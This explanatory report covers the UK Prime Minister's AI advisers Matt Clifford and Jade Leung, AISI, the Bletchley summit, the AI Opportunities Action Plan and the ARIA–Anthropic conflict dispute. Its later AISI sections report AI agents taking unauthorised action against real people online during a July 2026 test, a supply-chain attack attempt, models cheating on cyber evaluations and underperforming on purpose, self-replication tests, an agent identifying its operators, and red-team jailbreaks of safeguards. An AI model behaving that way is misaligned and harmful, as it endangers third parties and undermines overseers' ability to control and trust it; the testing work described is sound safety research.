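# The UK Prime Minister's AI advisers: Matt Clifford and Jade Leung

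## What does the Prime Minister's AI adviser do, and who holds the post now?

The British Prime Minister appoints an adviser on artificial intelligence (AI). Keir Starmer, Prime Minister until July 2026, filled the post twice. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, held it from January to July 2025. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the government body that tests advanced AI models, held it from August 2025 to the end of September 2026, by which time Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer. Neither is the adviser now. Clifford works for Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and Leung is Vice-Chair of the testing body.

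No 10 (10 Downing Street) is the Prime Minister's own office, which has a small staff and lacks the large budgets and programmes of a ministry. DSIT, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was the ministry with most of the responsibility for AI from 2023 until Burnham abolished it in July 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests what the most capable models can do and how well their safeguards hold. It calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It grew out of a 2023 meeting at No 10 between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a public funder of high-risk research. Clifford became its chair in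 2022 and already held that post when he began advising prime ministers on AI.

### What an adviser can and cannot do

The adviser has access to the Prime Minister but no formal authority. Ministers make the decisions and answer for them in Parliament, and only Parliament can pass a law. Each department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, answers to Parliament for the department's spending. An adviser who wants a policy adopted has to persuade someone who holds one of these powers. Much of the job is also bringing people together across departments and speaking for the government to companies and other countries.

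Clifford's published terms fit this description closely. The UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025) lists four tasks. Three were to advise on growing the AI sector and spreading AI through the economy, on attracting talented people and entrepreneurs to Britain, and on strengthening "sovereign AI capability", roughly the country's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign firms. The other was "ambassadorial" and included dealing with the leading AI companies. None of the tasks concerned the dangers of AI. Clifford was to bring together a team from No 10 and DSIT and help carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, his own 50 recommendations to government, but the officials in DSIT's AI Opportunities Unit worked for the department and not for him. The post was unpaid.

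Leung's terms were much shorter and had a different emphasis. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) dropped the word "Opportunities" from the job title and gave her two tasks, helping to unlock the benefits of "transformative AI" and preparing the country for its impacts. The notice did not define "transformative AI", but researchers generally use the term for AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Growth remained part of the role, since the notice tied her work to the Plan for Change, Starmer's economic programme. Preparing for AI's impacts was a new part of the written role, and Starmer gave the role to someone who already worked on testing AI models.

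Both advisers reported to the Prime Minister and to the Secretary of State who ran DSIT. Leung also split her time between No 10 and AISI. The notice of her appointment did not mention pay.

The government published far more about the conditions attached to Clifford's appointment, because he had many investments in technology companies. Under the UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), he had to recuse himself from any discussion or decision in which he had a financial interest, and from all public procurement decisions while he held the post. He could make no new investments in companies whose main business was AI, AI safety tools, digital skills or computing infrastructure, and he needed the permanent secretary's agreement to change the size of his existing holdings. He agreed to sell his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, and by February 2025 the register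 recorded the sale as complete. He could take no part in the investment decisions of Entrepreneur First, the venture capital firm he co-founded and ran, during the appointment or for ten weeks afterwards.

Under these conditions, Clifford reported to the Prime Minister, but a civil servant ruled on his shareholdings and on any new job he wanted to take while in the post.

### The appointments, 2023 to 2026

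The table lists the two advisers' government appointments on AI. Clifford's dates come from his register of interests, which DSIT last updated in February 2025. Leung's come from the notice of her appointment and from the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

| Person | Appointment | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Prime Minister's Representative to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | 1 August 2023 | 2 November 2023 |
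| Matt Clifford | Member of the AI Safety Institute Advisory Board | 3 November 2023 | "Ongoing" in February 2025 |
| Matt Clifford | Lead Reviewer of the AI Opportunities Action Plan | 22 July 2024 | 3 September 2024 |
| Matt Clifford | Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser | 13 January 2025 | 12 January 2026 in the register; he left at the end of July 2025 |
| Jade Leung | Chief Technology Officer of AISI | Before August 2025 | End of September 2026 |
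| Jade Leung | Prime Minister's AI adviser | Announced 15 August 2025 | End of September 2026 |
| Jade Leung | Vice-Chair of AISI | Announced 23 September 2026 | Current |
| Jade Leung | Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce | Announced 23 September 2026 | Current |

Clifford's one-year term was due to end in January 2026, but he left for family reasons a little over halfway through. Starmer's government named Leung about two weeks later. The register is inconsistent about Clifford's role at AISI. Its list of appointments gives his role as member of the advisory board, but the conditions further down describe him as the Institute's Vice-Chair, the title Leung now has.

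### The arrangement since July 2026

Burnham took office in the week of 23 July 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). Within days he had abolished DSIT, and with it one of the two offices to which the AI adviser reported. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes where DSIT's responsibilities went. The business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, took AI adoption and preparedness, along with frontier and emerging technologies, and ARIA answers to it. The culture department took the Government Digital Service and the government's AI incubator. AISI moved to a new central department, the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

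The same office houses the AI Taskforce, which Burnham launched on 24 July. It is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce from which AISI grew. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) makes the Taskforce responsible for directing and carrying out the government's whole AI strategy, with an emphasis on growth and the use of AI in public services. It is modelled on the Vaccines Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic, a small unit with a clear line to the Prime Minister. Lord Vallance, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser from 2018 to 2023 and more recently science minister, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it politically and attends Cabinet without being a full member. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service. In August the government named Ollie Ilott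 to run the unit as director general, a grade just below permanent secretary, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

People disagree about whether this makes AI policy stronger or weaker. Baroness Smith, speaking for the government, told the House of Lords that technology runs through every industry and public service and so should not have its own department. Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress among DSIT's faults. But Ball thought AI policy was the most fragmented part of the new structure, and doubted how much of it the AI minister would oversee from day to day. One consultant who works with the government told him that no work would get done before September or October. At the end of November, four months after Burnham abolished DSIT, the AISI web page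 carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still placed the Institute inside that department, a small sign that the move took even longer.

In 2025 Clifford, and then Leung, had direct access to the Prime Minister on AI, which few others in government shared. Vallance now has that access too, along with staff to support the Taskforce he chairs. The Taskforce's remit includes much of what Clifford's terms covered (growth, adoption and the delivery of a plan). The announcement of 24 July did not mention the adviser, although Leung remained in the post for another two months.

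### The letter of 29 November and Burnham's statement

AISI can also contact the Prime Minister directly. On 29 November 2026, its director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a letter about the pace of AI development. Burnham asked them to make it public, and his office published the four-page letter the next day, according to its entry on the government's website (AI Security Institute, 2026).

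Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They wrote that AI companies already use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up the work. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports their figures for hacking and other cyber tasks: the length of task AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, the doubling time had dropped below five months by February 2026, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Task length is usually measured by the time a human expert would need. Doubling every eight months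 is nearly a threefold increase in a year, and doubling every five months is more than fivefold.

The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They were firmer about safety techniques, finding no reliable evidence that these would be adequate for much more capable systems. Their most important point for policy was that clear proof of a sharp acceleration might arrive only after it had begun. If they are right, a government that waits for proof will act too late, so acting in time means relying on a judgement its own experts call uncertain.

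The long extracts from the letter in *Burnham* (Self, 2026) contain only warnings, with no request for a law, a budget or a pause. The requests came from Burnham. On 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, and his office issued a statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). No 10 also published his two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

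Burnham asked other governments to agree on four "guardrails":

- People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and to step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

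He wants these in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. He conceded to the MPs that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and to share its expertise with other countries.

Burnham asked less of the companies. He said they should be "transparent and responsible", and that the AI Security Institute (AISI) would offer them independent evaluation, meaning structured tests of what their models can do and how well the safeguards work. The statement contained no plan to make these tests compulsory. This matches AISI's position in October, when its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that it did not seek to impose requirements on developers. Burnham did promise legislation, the Cyber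 Security and Resilience Bill, which sets rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers. The bill was topical because a cyberattack had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham believed that the attackers had used AI tools. He also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

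### The search for a successor

The adviser's post appears to be vacant. When the Cabinet Office announced on 23 September that Leung would step back at the end of the month, it promised a new adviser "in due course". EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report dated 22 October, listed an AI adviser among several people Burnham wanted for the No 10 policy unit, which had lost staff when Starmer left. Downing Street had not announced an appointment by 5 December. In his statement of 30 November, Burnham attributed his view of the risks to conversations with AISI and the heads of the AI companies, and did not mention an adviser.

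The job on offer in October differed slightly from those Clifford and Leung had held. Its holder would prepare for AI's effect on employment, especially on junior jobs in professional services and the graduates who would normally fill them. They would also advise Burnham on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and on the use of AI in public services. Leung still gives the government strategic advice on AI safety and security in her two new roles, although she no longer works on it full-time.

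## What did Matt Clifford do in government, and why was his move to Anthropic disputed?

Before he worked for Sunak, Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies and invests in them, and became ARIA's first chair, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*.

### The Bletchley summit

Clifford and Jonathan Black, a civil servant then on leave at Oxford University, were Rishi Sunak's representatives for the AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Such representatives, often called sherpas, negotiate most of a summit's text before the politicians arrive. Clifford explained the work to MPs on 8 November, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He had been in touch with the White House and the US Commerce Department weekly and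 then daily, had spent a lot of time with the European Commission, and had worked with the Chinese government over the summer. Straight after the hearing, he was due to take a train to brief the French negotiators, whose country would host a later summit.

Britain invited China to the summit, which Clifford considered a large step for the international governance of AI because China was by most measures the second-biggest power in the field. All 28 countries could attend the first day. On the second, the organisers excluded China from a session on security testing that Sunak chaired for "like-minded" countries, but China joined a session on scientific cooperation chaired by the Secretary of State. Some journalists took this to mean that China had refused to sign up to testing. Clifford denied any disagreement and told MPs that he and his colleagues had planned the separate sessions from early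 on. Testing gives a government intrusive access to a company's models. He added that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, and Western ones did not serve customers inside it. When Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, pointed out that this could change, Clifford replied that Chinese models were unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime, although the two sides' standards might converge.

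All 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley declaration. It was their first shared statement of what frontier AI is, what risks it carries and how they might work together to reduce them. The negotiators had to keep it fairly general to get so many signatures, and it placed no formal obligations on anyone.

The testing agreement was more practical. Nine developers agreed with the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea to let governments test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. Seven of the nine had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The organisers added Mistral, a French company that favours open-source models, and Elon Musk's X. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the state should be involved because companies did not know enough about the worst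 cyber and biological threats to test for them properly, and because they were under growing pressure to hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, when it had no serious rival, and Clifford doubted that it could wait that long again.

Governments would test each model in the form the public would use. They did not ask for the weights, the numbers that make up the model. They also could not enforce the deal. When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, pressed him, Clifford agreed that the companies could in theory withdraw the next day, though he believed they had signed in good faith.

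The 28 governments also commissioned a "State of the Science" report from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Each country would nominate experts, mostly academics without large commercial interests, and a small secretariat would draft it. Clifford hesitantly compared it to the work of the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science. The report would summarise existing research and make no recommendations. Bell worried that it would be out of date by the time it was published. Clifford replied that Bengio had committed to finishing by the next summit, about six months away in South Korea.

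#### Did the summit neglect present harms?

Critics complained that the summit focused on possible catastrophes and neglected the harm AI was already doing, and that the organisers had shut out groups concerned with that harm. Clifford told MPs that he counted bias as a safety risk. AISI researchers had opened one of the summit's roundtables with a demonstration of bias in which a model gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class. Emran Mian, the DSIT official who appeared beside Clifford, responded to the complaint about excluded groups. He said that civil society organisations had attended, that the department had published their names, and that reports of a split between the two camps were "massively oversold".

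The demonstration is good evidence that bias was on the agenda, but the critics were largely right about where the effort went. Clifford himself described the summit as focused on catastrophic risk, and the testing agreement covered only extreme risks. He defended this focus by arguing that unusually powerful systems deserve unusual scrutiny, which a handful of very large companies can afford but small firms cannot. For most other uses of AI, he thought existing regulators needed more staff and skills rather than new powers. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, replied that the government should check this rather than assume it.

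### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Clifford's second job in government was to lead the review behind the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which had little to do with catastrophic risk. Starmer's ministers commissioned the plan within days of winning the 2024 election. Clifford led the review that summer, and the government published the plan on 13 January 2025, the day he became the Prime Minister's adviser.

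In *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Clifford (2025) justified spending on AI as an "asymmetric bet". If progress in AI slows, Britain still benefits from the computers it has bought, the people it has trained and the systems it already uses. If progress continues, a country without a stake in the technology will have to leave the important decisions to others. Preparing too little is therefore a worse mistake than preparing too much. The argument depends on Britain being able to buy a real stake, and Clifford admitted that the leading companies were so far ahead that private investors alone would not fund a British challenger in the next two or three years. He proposed an activist state, modelled on Japan's and Singapore's economic planners in the 1960s.

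The 50 recommendations follow from this and fall into three groups. The first covers what AI needs, above all computing power and data. Clifford wanted the AI Research Resource, the publicly funded supercomputers that researchers use, to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. Better chips would keep the cost from rising by the same factor. He also wanted AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get faster planning approval and quicker connections to clean power. He had in mind former industrial towns and coastal Scotland, which had spare energy capacity.

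The second group is about the use of AI. Clifford thought public bodies had many small AI trials but few large successes, so he proposed a cycle he called "Scan > Pilot > Scale": look for promising tools, test them cheaply, and pay centrally to spread the ones that work. The third group is about British companies. In Recommendation 50, he called for a new unit that could make deals with private firms to secure as large a British stake as possible in frontier AI.

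In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), published the same day as the plan, ministers agreed to 47 of the 50 recommendations, partly agreed to two, and referred one to a consultation. A year later, the UK government reported in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50. The table compares the two documents on five of the main recommendations.

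| Recommendation | Reply, January 2025 | Reported progress, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Expand public computing power for AI at least twentyfold by 2030 | Agreed, starting with a supercomputer to double capacity | Isambard-AI in Bristol switched on in July 2025; sixfold growth at Cambridge due by spring 2026 |
| 4. Create AI Growth Zones | Agreed, with the first at Culham in Oxfordshire, starting at 100 megawatts | Five zones, £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs |
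| 7. Find at least five valuable public datasets to open to AI researchers | Agreed, with details to follow | More than £100 million for a National Data Library; work on health and education data |
| 23. Support and expand AISI | Agreed, with a promise to consult on a law and give AISI a statutory basis | £240 million for AISI, which had tested 30 models |
| 50. Create a unit to win a stake in frontier AI | Agreed | Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million |

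#### Regulation and copyright

Clifford called the country's "pro-innovation" approach to regulation a strength and wanted to keep it. But he asked the government to say quickly how it would regulate the most powerful models, and to do so without damaging the trust AISI had built, much of which depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. Ministers promised to consult on legislation covering the critical risks of such models. Their progress report a year later described AISI's funding, staff and tests at length, but its account of safety and regulation mentioned no such law and no change in AISI's legal status. Frontier testing was still voluntary when Burnham made his statement in November 2026. Two months earlier, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, had told Parliament about AI agents that acted beyond their operators' intentions. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had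 all reported such incidents.

Clifford was bolder about industry regulators. He wanted each to publish an annual account of how it had helped AI innovation. If that failed, he suggested, the government could consider a central body that could license trials of AI products despite a sector's own rules and accept liability for the risks. The government marked this recommendation "agree" but changed it considerably. It would "request" reports where Clifford had written "require", ask only regulators with significant AI activity, and not adopt the central body. By January 2026 it was gathering evidence on a similar idea, an AI Growth Lab to supervise trials of products that current regulation hinders. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) counted only half of the recommendations on regulation as met and gave the government "a solid C", or perhaps a B minus, overall.

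Ministers accepted every recommendation at least in part, except one on copyright. It concerned text and data mining, which means copying large numbers of works so that software can analyse them, as developers do when they train AI models. British law allowed this without permission only for non-commercial research. The EU also allows commercial mining unless the owner of a work has opted out, and Clifford wanted rules "at least as competitive". The government had already opened a consultation on 17 December 2024, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025). The trouble with an opt-out for writers and musicians is that they have to refuse permission, where previously developers had to ask for it. Clifford argued that uncertainty was hurting the creative industries as well as AI companies. He also proposed a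 collection of British media with the copyright cleared, which the country could license abroad. The government partly accepted this proposal, and by January 2026 twelve cultural institutions were piloting a marketplace for such material.

#### How much had the government delivered by late 2026?

Ministers gave the official score of 38 out of 50 to their own work, and a commitment could count as met whether a project had started or finished. Some of the successes they listed were under way before Clifford reported. The government's reply of January 2025 already named Isambard-AI among the machines researchers would soon be using. AI was assisting with a third of NHS chest X-rays by 2026, but the Action Plan itself lists the fund behind this work as an existing scheme.

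The Growth Zones have attracted the most criticism. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* gave a "mixed initial assessment" of their local benefits. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reported that very few applications were coming through the planning system, though one commentator quoted there thought developers might be waiting for grid connections and clearer policy. The investment figures are doubtful too. Starmer's government had said the North East zone was set to attract up to £20 billion. EuropeanPowell (2026), in *Zoned by the Applicants*, reports that DSIT told campaigners, in response to a freedom of information request, that this was an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply and that nobody had committed the money. Ten large data centres in the region already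 had planning permission six months before the government announced the zone.

Those findings come from *Zoned Out*, which the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption published on 27 October 2026 with advice from EuropeanPowell. The group examined two years of ministers' meetings about data centres and found that 84% were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, both after choosing their areas as zones, and no environmental organisations. Spotlight on Corruption wants a pause on new zones and data centres until the government sets strict criteria.

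The government has continued to support AI infrastructure. In August it announced a £300 million investment in the Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone, which it expects to support more than 3,400 jobs (Cabinet Office, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, 2026). In November the growth minister said that data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*, 2026).

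Progress on the use of AI in public services is harder to measure. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, criticised the government for having a vision for digital services but no clear plan for achieving it. The MPs thought its claim of £45 billion in annual savings was hype and found ministers "worryingly comfortable" with depending on a few large suppliers such as Microsoft and Palantir. Their inquiry covered digital government as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about Clifford's recommendations. In the private sector, the "champions" he had proposed for key industries published their AI adoption plans in June 2026 (Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026)).

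### Clifford's investments

Clifford was a career investor in technology companies when he wrote a plan for the AI industry. The UK government register of February 2025 lists 39 companies in which he still held shares directly, four more in which he held shares through a partnership, and six private funds. The companies included Helsing, a German company that makes AI for defence, and the San Francisco Compute Company.

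Clifford had to try to sell his shares in Faculty but could keep his shares in other companies. The terms capped the price of the Faculty shares at their value when he signed the agreement, so he could not profit if his appointment made the company worth more. The register lists these conditions only for his post as adviser, which began four months after he finished the review.

The rules for leaving were lighter. Besides the ten-week restriction on his work for Entrepreneur First, he had to discuss with the permanent secretary any confidential information that might affect his own investments. The published conditions set no waiting period for working at an AI company, and he joined Anthropic more than a year after leaving Downing Street. The later dispute was mainly about his still being chair of ARIA, a public post.

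### The dispute over ARIA and Anthropic

Anthropic hired Clifford as managing director of international affairs, to handle its relations with governments outside North America. Chris McDonald (2026), a minister in the new business department that sponsors ARIA, set out the sequence of events in a letter of 18 September. Officials learned of the job on 31 July. They decided that Clifford could take it and remain ARIA's chair, and in August agreed safeguards with the interim permanent secretary. Clifford would withdraw from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and nobody was to use information he had gained at ARIA to the company's advantage.

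Clifford's new job became public on 2 September. Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan that keeping both posts created "a clear conflict of interest". Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked what assessment officials had made and how they would protect commercially valuable information. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve.

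Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. He wrote that he did not want his new job to become "a distraction from ARIA's incredible work". The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Clifford said nobody had asked him to go. Both accounts may be accurate, since MPs can pressure someone to leave without formally asking.

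ARIA already had a commercial licence for Anthropic's technology, as well as licences from other AI providers. Anthropic said that Clifford took no part in those discussions and could not see them, because ARIA's executives handled them behind an "ethical wall" with outside lawyers. ARIA said that the department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed robust safeguards. The Next Web found no evidence that Clifford had done anything improper, and nobody had accused him of it.

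The critics' argument does not depend on misconduct. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) pointed out that ARIA's chair can see confidential information about British companies, and that Anthropic, which had bought at least four start-ups in 2026, might want to buy some of those companies. Even if Clifford recused himself from one decision, he would still know what he had learned in others. This seems to me the hardest problem for the August safeguards to address, because they relied on Clifford and ARIA to keep such knowledge from being used.

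The other objection was that Clifford's new job could disadvantage British AI companies and the government. He had urged the government to build up those companies, and openDemocracy argued that they would now compete for public contracts against a lobbyist who knew every senior politician and official who mattered. Clifford explained his move by saying that Anthropic "took seriously" people's wish for real agency over how AI is used. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told the Guardian that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution. That concern would apply even if Clifford had given up his role at ARIA before joining Anthropic.

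McDonald agreed that Clifford would stay as interim chair until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. (openDemocracy gave the period as six months, but the minister's letter makes it two.) The terms for those two months were stricter than the ones officials had accepted in August:

- Clifford had to withdraw from decisions affecting the wider AI sector if they might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly.
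- He had to protect ARIA's information and any sensitive government information, and ARIA had to take care over what it shared.
- ARIA could agree no partnerships with Anthropic.
- He could not use the chair to help Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He had to raise any public position of Anthropic's that might appear to conflict with his duties at ARIA.

ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using these safeguards. The ban on partnerships was the firmest because it did not depend on anyone's judgement, whereas most of the others required Clifford to recognise a conflict and act on it. McDonald expressed confidence in the arrangements but asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts of interest. Onwurah had asked to see the August assessment, but his letter only summarised it.

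## What did Jade Leung do at the AI Security Institute and in Downing Street?

Leung came to the post from research and AI policy, whereas Clifford had come from investing. She wrote her Oxford doctoral thesis, dated July 2019, on who will govern AI, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jade Leung (engineer)*. She also helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then based at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and led its research and partnerships, according to GovAI's profile *Jade Leung*. UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to the prime minister* (2025) reports that she joined OpenAI in 2021 as a governance and policy adviser, rose to governance lead, and left for the British government in October 2023.

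Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, writes that Leung left OpenAI to become the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer. But the institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, lists her appointment to that job among the changes since February, so she had probably worked there for some months first.

### What she helped to build

In May 2024 AISI had just over 30 researchers. It had recently announced plans for a San Francisco office and released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, to the public. By the time Leung was also advising Starmer, the institute listed more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to public supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star. AISI pays staff, apart from senior leaders, up to £145,000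 a year. That is high for the civil service, but some staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

Leung shares the credit for this growth with several others. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the Institute. When Leung stepped down, the Cabinet Office credited her with a leading role in setting up AISI and with helping to build its research capability and programme of work. That seems a fair description of a chief technology officer's job, although it cites no particular test or decision as hers.

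### How AISI tests a model

AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how it tests models. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI first needed access to the model, and was the only government body outside the United States to get it.

AISI then tested the model in two ways, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model has to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a practice system. Mythos Preview did somewhat better on these than earlier models. Its lead over them was much larger on simulated attacks, in which a model has to complete a long series of steps on a computer network AISI built for the purpose. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would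 take a human expert about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI limited the models to 100 million tokens (chunks of text) and found that results were still improving at that limit, so the scores are more of a minimum than a maximum for what the model could do.

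AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI tested a newer version a month later. The newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

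A different team tests safeguards by posing as attackers. Its members try to get a model to give answers its developer has forbidden, and record how much expert time this takes. In spring 2026 they needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. They give their findings to the company, whose engineers try to fix the weakness and report back.

AISI also sends results to ministers, officials and the security agencies. For its first two years it shared them mainly inside government and with the companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the UK government promises that ministers will use the findings to inform policy. That is a general aim, and outsiders can't easily tell which decisions a test has changed.

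### What the tests found

The AI Security Institute published its first summary of this work, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report covers more than 30 models, the latest from October 2025, so today's models are well ahead of the ones it describes.

The first concerns biology. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol, or step-by-step instructions, for a procedure involving viruses. Some could use a frontier model and others only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. For example, if one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, slightly more than half would succeed with AI. Writing a feasible protocol doesn't show that someone could carry it out, but AISI also reported that novices with access to a model could succeed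 at hard tasks in a real laboratory.

AISI's tests of safeguards had mixed results. It compared two leading models released six months apart, measuring how long an expert needed to find a "universal" way past the safeguards, one that works for many different harmful requests. This took 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily. Safeguards against other kinds of request were often much easier to get past, and AISI found a universal weakness in every system it tested. How well models resisted attack depended mainly on how much work a company had put into its defences, while the models' capability explained only about a tenth of the variation.

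AISI also tests for skills that a model would need to escape human control. One is self-replication, in which a model obtains money and computing power and copies itself onto other machines. On 11 simplified tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were good at the early stages, such as buying computing power, and much worse at copying themselves and keeping the copies running. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, and had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

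These scores reflect a model's ability only if it tries to do the task without cheating. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities, which makes a high score harder to interpret. A model might also do badly on purpose. Models could do this when told to, and AISI's methods for detecting it were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task.

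### The incident of July 2026

One of AISI's tests went wrong while Leung was chief technology officer. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) traces them to a single cyber challenge, run 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet.

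AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters to see what they could do with few restrictions, so the agents did not have to break out of anything. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and AISI published an account a week later. In October it published a study of why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). AISI also described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

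AISI deserves credit for disclosing this quickly, but the case weakens the assumption that a dangerous model is safe when experts are testing it. AISI had already studied the problem closely. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out which organisation was running it and who one of the operators was.

### What AISI depends on

AISI cannot stop a release or make a company hand over a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls AISI's work "invaluable" but lists ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety, including the lack of legal powers over access and deployment. The MPs point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own assessment of a model differs from AISI's.

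Accounts differ on how much the companies reveal about their methods. AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches", but The Star reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if the companies talk about their safety work but keep the training secret.

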